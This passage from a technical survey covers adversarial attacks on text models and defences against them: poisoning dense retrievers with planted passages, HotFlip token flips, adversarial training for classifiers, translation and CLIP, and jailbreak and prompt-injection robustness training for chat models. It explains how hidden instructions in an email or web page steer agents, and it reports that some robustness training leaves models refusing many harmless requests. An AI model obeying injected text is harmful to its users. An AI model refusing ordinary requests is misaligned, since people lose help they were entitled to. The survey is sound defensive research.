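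It also fits their test of an attacker who knows no queries. They grouped the collection's passages and aimed each planted passage at the mean vector of one group. On both Contriever models, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection was enough to reach more than 80% of queries. That is about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. A very long vector can rank highly for many queries without closely matching any of them. The same attack had little effect on DPR-nq, DPR-mul and Dragon+. The attacker still needs the retriever's parameters and a sample of the collection.

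Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of seven retrievers, and most of the success rates were 0%. But the passages do work well on new subjects when the retriever stays the same. Zhong and colleagues used Natural Questions to make 50 passages for Contriever, and these were retrieved for 94.1% of the queries in FiQA.

The triggers for entailment models transferred far better between models, probably because those models had learned the same bias from the same data. The planted passages seem to depend on how one network arranges its vectors, and other networks arrange theirs differently. The passages also had no effect on BM25, a standard search method that matches words directly.

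### Newer retrievers

Many current retrievers are built from large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the faster attack on several of them in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The table also includes two older designs, Contriever-MS and BGE-M3, for comparison. The questions in HotpotQA require facts from more than one article.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 passages | Natural Questions, 50 passages | HotpotQA, 50 passages |
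|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 78.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer retrievers resist the attack much better, but the use of large language models may not be the only reason. Contriever-MS is the only one of the five that ranks passages by dot product. The others use cosine similarity, so a long vector gives no advantage. BGE-M3 isn't built from a large language model, yet its results are much closer to Linq's than to Contriever-MS's. Transfer between retrievers was again below 1% in every case.

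A low success rate for one search also doesn't rule out better searches. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of text optimisation, reports success rates of 72% to 76% with ten passages on two embedding models. Its attack also aims at the average vector of the target queries. For E5, an open model, the attack used GASLITE, the gradient-based search described earlier. The other model, from OpenAI, was available only through an online service, so the attack used random search without gradients.

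Matching one known query is easier than matching many. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) starts from a string of punctuation and changes one character at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the string's similarity to the query. The method uses no gradients and tries up to 50,000 changes per query. On a small version of Qwen3, the resulting gibberish outscored the best relevant passage for between 42.2% and 95.3% of queries, depending on the dataset. The strings transferred poorly between models.

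Planted text matters more when a language model uses the search results to write an answer. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use HotFlip's ranking on a substitute retriever to choose some of the tokens in documents meant to mislead such systems.

### Altering text to protect a model

Token flips can also help defend a model against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper copy on the model's written reasoning, by making that reasoning less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* flips 30 tokens in each piece of reasoning. The altered text has to affect many inputs in a different sense from a trigger, because a copy trained on it should fail on questions that don't appear in it.

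The gradient for this task has to account for how the text changes the copy's parameters during training. Let $\theta$ be those parameters, $E$ the embeddings of the reasoning text, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. The method approximates training by a single step,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta, E),$$

and then estimates how the error on test questions at $\theta'$ changes with $E$. This requires second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of computation. A cheaper version skips the training step and simply chooses flips that raise the copy's current loss on the text. Both versions use a substitute model, because the company doesn't know which model a competitor will train.

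Both versions of the token-flipping method had at most a limited effect. The researchers suggest that 30 flips were too few, since a related method that altered embeddings changed over 100 tokens per text on average. The flips also rely on three approximations: a linear estimate, a simplified account of training and a substitute for the real copy.

Asking another language model to rewrite the whole text in obscure technical language worked far better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rewriting reduced one copy's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%. It also raised the accuracy of the original model's published answers from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes.

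## Training a model on flipped text

HotFlip can also supply training examples. A model trained on the misspellings that currently fool it may learn to handle them correctly. This is called adversarial training, and it needs a fast attack because the attack has to run again for every batch of text as the model changes.

### Training against the worst allowed text

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as lowering the average loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

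$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} J_\theta(x', y) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that an attacker may use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. For images, Mądry and colleagues used the set of all images whose pixels each lie within a small distance of the original's. For HotFlip, the set contains every text that can be made from $x$ within the budget of flips. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed model, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case loss for an input is low enough, no allowed change to that input can fool the model.

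Finding the true maximum loss for a text would require running the model on every allowed version. HotFlip instead uses a version that is damaging according to its linear estimate.

Once the attack has found the worst version, the model can train on it like any other example. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for smooth losses, a small step that lowers the loss on the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Their networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

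This reasoning depends on the attack finding the worst version. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and a text has two allowed versions, with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta - 2)^2$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the losses are 0.25 and 2.25, so the second version is worse. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 on that version moves $\theta$ to 0.8 and lowers the worst-case loss to 1.44. If the attack picks the first version instead, the same kind of step moves $\theta$ to 0.4 and raises the worst-case loss to 2.56.

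### One training step

With HotFlip as the attack, a training step works as follows:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on a batch of unaltered texts to get the one-hot gradient, keeping the parameters fixed.
2. Choose flips for each text from the estimated loss changes and make them, leaving the correct label as it is.
3. Add the altered texts to the batch.
4. Run a forward and a backward pass on the enlarged batch, and update the parameters to lower the loss.

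The next batch goes through the same steps with the updated parameters, so the flips always target the current model. Belinkov and Bisk instead made one noisy copy of the training set for each type of noise before training began, so their typos didn't depend on what the model had learned.

The unaltered texts stay in the batch so that the model remains accurate on normal text. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, give the two versions equal weight and minimise

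$$\tfrac{1}{2} J_\theta(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J_\theta(x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the text after HotFlip's changes.

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per text. The procedure above takes three of each: one to choose the flips, one to train on the original and one to train on the altered text. This fits Ebrahimi (2018), which reports that adversarial training took three to four times as long as ordinary training for both news classification and translation. A beam search would take far longer, so the training attack makes all its flips from a single gradient.

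### Results on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on the AG's News classifier they had attacked earlier. The training attack flipped 20% of the characters in each story. They chose this share because it gave the best accuracy on stories held out from training. Both training and testing used only flips, and the test attack was a beam search on the full test set.

They compared HotFlip training with two alternatives. One flipped random characters to random symbols, and the other added noise to the character embeddings.

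| Training | Error on unaltered stories | Success rate of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered stories only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training gave the best results on both measures. The share of attacks that failed rose from under 2% to about 31%. Ebrahimi also found that the attacker needed more flips to fool the trained classifier.

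The improvement on unaltered stories is much smaller, about 47 of the 7,600 test stories, so some of it could be chance. Still, training on text with a fifth of its letters wrong did not make the classifier worse on normal text.

Training on random flips barely helped, likely because the model had little to learn from them. Random typos fooled the original classifier less than 3% of the time, so its loss on a randomly altered story was usually low already. HotFlip's flips are more likely to produce errors that training can correct.

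### Adding noise to embeddings

The noise in this comparison comes from the method of Miyato and colleagues, which moves the embeddings a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in a text, the noise is

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets its length. With $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise is (0.06, 0.08), and the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. No other vector of length 0.1 has a higher estimate.

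HotFlip maximises the same product of gradient and movement, but it allows only movements from one symbol's embedding to another's.

A model could make the noise harmless by learning embeddings so large that a shift of 0.1 hardly matters. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, with common words weighted more heavily.

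Random noise of the same length is much weaker, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The embeddings of a 200-character story contain 5,000 numbers, so the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014. The estimated change in loss is then about 1.4% of the change from gradient-based noise, and random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. When Miyato and colleagues compared the two on film reviews, every version of adversarial training beat every version with random noise.

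On AG's News, training with gradient-based noise lowered the attacker's success rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with 29 for training with HotFlip's flips. This is probably because noise changes each letter's embedding only slightly, while a flip replaces it with another letter's. The test also favored HotFlip training, because the attacker used the same kind of change that the model had trained on.

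Embedding noise did better in later work. FreeLB (2019) takes several small gradient steps on the embeddings, instead of one, before each parameter update. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences against word substitution and found that a variant of FreeLB outperformed the others, including some newer ones. The advantage of real flips in the news experiment may therefore not extend to word-level models or to stronger forms of noise.

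Researchers still use FreeLB. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with three noise steps for each update. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a language model for a competition on logical reasoning. The team tried FreeLB on a small version of the model, and a method that needed less computation achieved the same score of 57.53. They dropped FreeLB for the larger version because the extra passes took too long.

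### Why most attacks on the news classifier still succeeded

Ebrahimi and colleagues consider a 69% success rate too high, and attribute it mainly to the difference between the two attacks. The beam search used at test time could find damaging combinations of flips that the one-gradient training attack had missed and that the classifier had not been trained on.

The training texts are also more heavily damaged than the texts that fool the classifier. They have 20% of their characters wrong, while successful attacks on the original classifier changed only about 4% on average. Training on such damaged stories may not prepare a model for a few well-chosen character changes.

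Mądry and colleagues saw a similar problem with images. When they allowed large changes to the pixels, networks trained on the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, learned to handle only the images that this attack produces. These networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. When the allowed changes were small, the loss was often close enough to linear for training on the one-step attack to work. A flip can't be made small, so text probably resembles the case with large changes.

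Training on images altered by projected gradient descent worked better. A network trained with a seven-step version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. The equivalent for text would be to train on changes found by greedy or beam search, which takes far more computation.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found a further risk in training on an attack that uses a single gradient. The training loss can fall because the model becomes robust, or because the model's loss becomes so curved near the training inputs that a linear estimate no longer finds damaging changes. In the second case, the attack fails during training, but damaging changes still exist.

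They measured this in Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. Before adversarial training, the changes chosen by a one-step attack and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13. Afterwards it was 0.02, so the single gradient had become a much worse guide. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so it had not vanished.

The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images altered using its own gradient, but 36.3% of images altered using the gradient of a different network, Inception v4. An attacker without access to the trained network's parameters would therefore have done better than one with access. Tramèr and colleagues then also trained on images altered to fool other, fixed networks. Those images don't depend on the model's own parameters, so training can't make them less damaging by distorting the model's gradient.

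HotFlip training also uses a single gradient, so it carries the same risk. The beam search at test time recomputes the gradient but still relies on it, so some of the 31% of news stories that withstood the attack may have damaging flips that the search didn't find.

### Trying every allowed typo

Huang and colleagues checked for missed attacks by running their models on every allowed version of each text. To make this feasible, they let each letter change only to one neighbouring key and allowed at most three typos in a film-review sentence from SST and two in an AG's News story. Even so, an SST sentence could have up to 1,436,026 versions, and a news story up to 260,282.

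The table gives the accuracy of small convolutional classifiers. A text counts as correct under the exhaustive search only if the model labels every allowed version correctly.

| Training | SST, unaltered | SST, HotFlip | SST, exhaustive | AG's News, unaltered | AG's News, HotFlip | AG's News, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text only | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
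| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| With HotFlip's typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| With bounds on all typos | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST, HotFlip training raised true robustness from 10.3% to 25.8%, a much smaller improvement than testing with HotFlip alone suggests. The trained model's accuracy under HotFlip attack is just four points below its accuracy on unaltered text, but the exhaustive search shows that nearly half of all the test sentences withstood HotFlip and still had a version that fooled the model.

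The exhaustive search changed the label of "you've seen them a million times" from negative to positive by replacing "seen" with "sern". HotFlip missed this change, although it takes only one flip.

HotFlip training also widened the gap between the two tests on SST, from 26 to 49 points. Training may have made the gradient less informative, but Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. On AG's News, the gap narrowed from 10 points to 4, and accuracy under the exhaustive search rose by 16.5 points. HotFlip training can therefore make a model more robust, but testing with HotFlip alone can't measure by how much.

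Huang and colleagues connect the size of the gap to the number of versions of a sentence an attacker can choose from. When they replaced words in SST with synonyms, a sentence had at most 5,136 versions, and the HotFlip-trained model scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive search.

The last row of the table gives results for a training method that calculates a range containing each unit's output for every allowed typo, passes these ranges through the network, and trains on the worst output they permit. It doesn't search for a bad example, and it takes two forward passes regardless of the number of typos. The resulting SST model was almost as accurate under the exhaustive search as on unaltered text, but its accuracy on unaltered text was 5.6 points lower than with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expect the ranges to be less precise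 in deeper ones.

### Training translation systems

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained translation models with their one-shot attack, which makes one edit in every word: a flip, insertion, deletion or swap. They matched the proportions of these edits to collections of real human errors, in which the four types accounted for 64% of the errors in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German. This training took about three times as long as ordinary training.

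The translation systems needed to train on both unaltered and altered sentences to translate normal text well. Mądry and colleagues had trained their image networks only on attacked images, but an attacked image stays close to the original. The translation attack puts an error in nearly every word, so a system trained only on attacked sentences would rarely see correct spelling.

The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English systems, with one training method per row and one test per column. "Scrambled" means all the letters of each word are in random order. The random edits are of the same four kinds as the gradient-chosen ones, in the same proportions.

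| Training | Unaltered | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Human errors | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 | 15.16 |
| Scrambled | 36.06 | 18.54 | 8.31 | 36.10 | 8.76 | 7.14 | 19.14 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
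| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Human errors, keyboard typos and scrambled | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, human errors and scrambled | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

The first average differs from the published figure of 15.95, which doesn't match the six scores in its row.

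Training on gradient-chosen edits raised the French system's score under the gradient-based attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered its score on unaltered text by 0.39 points. The German system's score under attack rose from 5.50 to 26.51, with no loss on unaltered text. The Czech system's score under attack rose from 5.93 to 19.42, with a loss of 0.91 points on unaltered text.

Training on gradient-chosen edits also helped with easier errors. On random edits, the system trained this way did as well as the one trained on random edits (32.72 versus 32.62). It also scored 31.18 on keyboard typos, which it had not specifically trained on. But the system trained on random edits scored only 13.60 on gradient-chosen ones.

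That last comparison is not quite even. To test a system trained on noisy text, Ebrahimi and colleagues first added the same noise to the test sentences and then made the gradient-chosen edits. The system trained on random edits therefore had to translate sentences that had been altered twice, while those given to the system trained on gradient-chosen edits had been altered only once. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this is fair because it matches each system's training data, but it probably exaggerates the difference between 13.60 and 31.94. The rise from 5.36 to 31.94 doesn't have this problem, because the ordinary system and the gradient-trained one both started from clean sentences.

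### Errors outside the training attack

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes that the training attack can make. Scrambling a word usually takes several edits, but the training attack made only one per word. The gradient-trained system scored 7.78 on scrambled text, compared with 4.75 for the ordinary system and 36.10 for a system trained on scrambled text.

Belinkov and Bisk had found a possible reason by examining the character filters of similar systems. In systems trained on scrambled words, each filter gave nearly the same weight to every position it covered, so it roughly averaged the letters and ignored their order. The weights varied much more in systems trained on keyboard typos or human errors. Spelling helps a system translate lightly damaged words, so training on single edits does little to make it ignore letter order.

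Human errors also remained difficult. The gradient-trained system scored 23.65 on them, the best of any system not trained on human errors, but far below the 33.23 of the system that was. In a sample of about 40 German errors, Belinkov and Bisk traced 34% to the sounds of the language, such as writing "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another 32% to missing letters. A gradient-based attack picks edits by their effect on the loss, not by how likely people are to make them. The system trained on human errors also had an advantage because some misspellings appear in both the training and test sentences.

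Mixing several sources of altered examples gave the best average in all three languages. Half of the altered examples were gradient-chosen edits, and the other half were human errors and scrambled words. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this an ensemble, after the method of Tramèr and colleagues, although the additional examples come from other kinds of noise rather than other models. In French, the mixture lost about two points against gradient-chosen edits and gained 26.6 on scrambled text. The average somewhat favours the mixture because the model had trained on the errors in three of the five noisy tests.

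The translation results look much stronger than the news results, but the two tests used different attacks. The news test used beam search, a stronger attack than the one used in training. The translation test used the same one-shot attack as training, with the same proportions of edits. The score of 31.94 therefore shows that the French system learned to handle the attack it was trained on, but not how well it would handle a greedy or beam search attack. The translation test was also untargeted, so it doesn't show whether training makes it harder to remove or replace a chosen word.

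## Later training methods and what replaced the one-hot gradient

An attack used in training has to be strong enough that the model also withstands better attacks later, and fast enough to run on every batch. HotFlip is fast because it chooses all its flips from one gradient, but a beam-search attack still succeeded 69% of the time against the news classifier trained on those flips. Most current models also take subword tokens as input, so there is no derivative for changing a single letter. Later methods therefore mostly find their training examples in other ways, and some don't search for examples at all.

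### Fifty positions, then fifty characters

In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed LEAF, a method for training CLIP to be robust to typos. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Image generators and search tools often use the text network on its own.

Charmer, their earlier attack, makes models robust when used in training, but it is slow. Its number of forward passes grows with the length of the text, so it is also hard to run on a whole batch at once. LEAF keeps Charmer's two steps and replaces the full search in each with a random sample:

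1. Put a space at each of 50 random positions, one at a time, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Put each of 50 random characters at that position, and keep the character with the highest loss.

LEAF takes 100 forward passes per text, regardless of the text's length. The fast version of Charmer takes 472 for a 200-character text. With 128 captions in a batch, each step of LEAF evaluates 6,400 altered captions in parallel.

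The loss is the squared distance between the altered caption's embedding and the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean caption. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{S_i'} \left\lVert f_{\text{orig}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S_i$ is a caption, $S_i'$ is a version with one edit, $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original text network with its parameters fixed, and $f_\theta$ is the copy in training. The method needs no labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, an image generator built on CLIP can use the new text network without retraining.

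The table compares LEAF with Charmer after one pass through the training captions, using a small version of CLIP. The models classify AG's News stories without having trained on that task. The test attack is the full version of Charmer with one edit. The number after each name is how many positions Charmer keeps or how many random samples LEAF takes at each step.

| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, one edit | Seconds per batch |
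|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-20 | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer-1 | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF-50 | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF-20 | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

LEAF-50 gives almost the same robustness as Charmer-20 in under 3% of the time. The full training run makes 30 passes through 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the attack would take about 17 hours with LEAF-50 and nearly 26 days with Charmer-20.

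LEAF raised the accuracy of a larger CLIP model, whose image network was already robust, from 44.5% to 63.2% under a one-character attack (63.3% in the paper's introduction). Accuracy on unaltered stories fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. The model trained only on single edits, but it also did better than the original against attacks with two to five edits.

Training on random edits, which LEAF makes when it samples only one position and one character, gave 9.9 of the 18.7 points. Random flips had barely helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier, but the beam search in that test could make many flips. When Huang and colleagues allowed at most two typos in a news story and checked every version, training on random typos gave 6.9 of the 16.5 points gained by training with HotFlip. Random edits may therefore be a reasonable substitute when the attacker can make very few edits. LEAF's loss may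 also help, because it penalizes any typo that moves the embedding, whereas a classifier learns little from a typo that leaves its answer unchanged.

### Edits that create real words

The same loss is a problem when an edit changes the meaning. If the attack turns "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a car", training pulls the embedding of the car caption towards that of the cat caption. CLIP classifies photographs by comparing them with captions like these, so its image classification gets worse too. When LEAF allowed any edit, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then forbade edits that create new English words, which kept accuracy at 72.6% with a similar gain in robustness on text.

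They chose to train on character changes because token attacks often change the meaning of the text. Training on token changes also doesn't protect against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found in their 2024 work on Charmer that an existing token-level defence raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

The robust text network also improves image search when queries are attacked. In one test, the attacker changed two characters of a query to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated text. The original model then ranked the correct picture first for 30.66% of queries, compared with 40.22% for the LEAF model. Without an attack, the figures were 49.11% and 48.71%. For the largest model in this test, the drop on unaltered queries was greater, from 60.64% to 55.98%.

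LEAF does not seem to have the problem Tramèr and colleagues had warned about, in which adversarial training makes a model's gradient less useful for finding attacks without making the model robust. The test attack doesn't use gradients, and a separate experiment found that gradients became more informative. In that experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a gradient-based search over tokens to try to reconstruct captions from their embeddings. The search recovered 34.4% of the words from the original model's embeddings and 46.4% from the LEAF model's.

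### HotFlip as one of several training attacks

The one-hot gradient is still useful for training when the attack replaces whole tokens. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used HotFlip to train three kinds of text-scoring model: dense retrievers, rerankers (which reorder search results) and reward models. They knew of no earlier work that had trained retrievers or rerankers against token changes chosen by gradient.

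A scoring model has no class label to preserve, so they penalise any rise in the score. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $s(x')$ the score after HotFlip's changes, the added loss is

$$w \, \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A change that lowers the score costs nothing, because an attacker who wants a bad text to rank highly would not make it.

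Tamber and colleagues also trained on random typos and word changes, on noise added to the embeddings, and on texts with an irrelevant sentence or the search query inserted. Each method generalised poorly to some of the other attacks. Combining methods could make the models more robust to an attack than training on that attack alone, and it improved their ordinary performance. To limit computation, the combined method picks one kind of text change at random for each text and adds the embedding noise to the whole batch.

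Their test attack runs for up to 512 steps and tries 256 candidates at each step. They found that models can look more robust than they are when the attack has a smaller budget. Testing HotFlip-trained models only against HotFlip had also overstated their robustness.

### Tokens, embedding noise or both

For chat models, adversarial training usually aims to keep the model from answering harmful requests, however an attacker phrases them. The training loss has three parts:

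$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x') \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x') \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $x'$ is a harmful request after the attack, $y_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful answer and $y_{\text{refuse}}$ is a refusal. Lowering the first two terms makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less so. The last term trains the model to give a useful answer $y$ to an ordinary request $x$, so that it remains helpful.

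Training on discrete attacks means finding real tokens for $x'$. R2D2, which does this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, took 16 hours on eight graphics cards for a model with 7 billion parameters. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) instead adds noise to the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, but takes several gradient steps to find that noise. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes CAT's efficiency to using these steps in place of a compute-intensive search over prompts.

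*MixAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by rewording a request and then adding noise to the embeddings of the new wording. The table gives its results for the Zephyr-7B chat model. The second column is the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the third is the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeded, and the fourth is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered.

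| Training | Token search succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| Token search (R2D2) | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Embedding noise (CAT) | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Rewordings | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Rewordings with noise (MixAT) | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT and token search | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

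Training on a single kind of attack left large gaps. R2D2 stopped the token search completely, but persuasive rewordings still succeeded on 65% of requests. The model trained on such rewordings resisted nearly all of them but remained vulnerable to token search. Training with embedding noise gave fair protection against token search, but one rewording attack still worked 55% of the time. Alternating between rewordings and noise reduced the success rate of any attack to 22.5%, so adding noise to training on rewordings improved protection further.

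The robustness test contained only 40 requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 67.5% and 15.0% is convincing because it amounts to 21 requests. The gain from 15.0% to 7.5% is uncertain because it amounts to only three, and the text of *MixAT* gives 12.5% where its table has 15.0%. Adding token search to a tenth of the training examples brought this smaller gain but raised the training time on one graphics card from about 2 hours to 16.

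MixAT also made the models less helpful, which knowledge tests alone would not show. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 56.2% to 55.8%, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 98.0% of harmless requests before MixAT and 40.0% after.

The researchers also had to update the attacks as the model changed during training. When they instead prepared all the altered examples in advance using the original model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

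### Lower costs and wider coverage

Adding noise to embeddings takes less computation than searching over tokens, but it still accounts for most of the computation in training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied a variant that adds the noise to a model's hidden layers. With eight gradient steps per example, the attack accounts for about two thirds of the computation. They ran the attack on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the units in some layers removed, and applied the noise to the full model. They also limited the number of trained parameters to 0.0118% of the model's parameter count. Together, these changes cut computation by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness.

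A stronger search doesn't help with requests unlike any in the training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models can resist a complicated optimised attack and still fail when someone rewrites the request in the past tense or translates it. Training with noise covers a small region around each example, and these rewordings lie outside it. Hu and colleagues used a second language model to generate many natural prompts that might lead to a given harmful answer, kept the 16 most effective for each type of request, and added noise to those. This made the models considerably more robust than training on a fixed set of requests.

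*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight in training to the examples where the attack does the most damage.

### Attacks written by another language model

A language model can also search for damaging text by writing candidates and testing them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads. For each training example, one language model proposes eight hidden instructions, the model in training responds to each, and another language model scores how far it followed them. The first model uses the best candidate and the feedback to write the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model in training trains on the strongest instruction found.

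The main test used a different search method, with up to 800 attempts at each task. It succeeded on 89.1% of tasks against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on preset injections. Training on injections found by search, with the same loss, reduced the success rate to 29.2%, and a new loss reduced it to 12.3%. The average score on six tests of usefulness was 47.5%, compared with 46.9% for the original model.

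The new loss resembles LEAF's. Chen and colleagues compare the trained model's behaviour on the attacked text with the original model's behaviour on the same text without the injection. Standard methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour on the attacked text, even though the original model often followed the attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues' approach suits prompt injection because the clean text always supplies a correct answer. A harmful request has no clean version, which may be one reason training against such requests so often makes a model refuse too much.

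Chen and colleagues tried embedding noise as an alternative that needs less computation, but rejected it. Across six configurations, preset injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on preset injections without noise. One configuration also scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.7% for the model trained without noise. The loss of usefulness is a clear disadvantage, but the security comparison is weak because it tested the models only on preset injections. The model with the 1.8% rate failed 89.1% of the time against a real search.

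The written attacks do not clearly take less computing time than gradient-based ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one minute per example on a graphics card, or about 319 card-hours for their 19,157 examples. Their own training run used 16 cards for 18 hours, or 288 card-hours, and also needed two outside language models. The written attacks are readable, while gradient-based attacks usually produce odd strings that a simple filter can catch. Training on readable text still gave some protection against the odd strings, since Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded only 5.8% of the time against the final model.

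Other models can reuse the finished injections. Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on them without a new search, and the success rate of the 800-attempt attack was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% after training on preset injections. MixAT had poor results from examples prepared in advance. These injections may have worked better because they came from a search that continued throughout another model's training, so many of them targeted a model that was already partly robust.

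### Bounding the effect of every allowed edit

Adversarial training tests only the edits its search finds. A certified method instead calculates a limit on how much any allowed edit could change the output. If the correct class still has the highest score at that limit, no allowed edit can cause a misclassification.

Huang and colleagues' method of calculating a range for each unit does this for replacements of one symbol by another. Let $x_0$ be the joined embeddings of a text and $p^{(m)}$ those of its $m$-th version with a single typo. For up to $\delta$ typos, they consider the region whose corners are $x_0$ and the points

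$$x_0 + \delta \, (p^{(m)} - x_0).$$

Every text with up to $\delta$ typos lies in this region. With $\delta = 2$, for example, a text with two typos is the midpoint between two corners. The smallest and largest outputs of each first-layer unit occur at corners, so the program can find the unit's range by checking only the corners. It then passes these ranges through the later layers.

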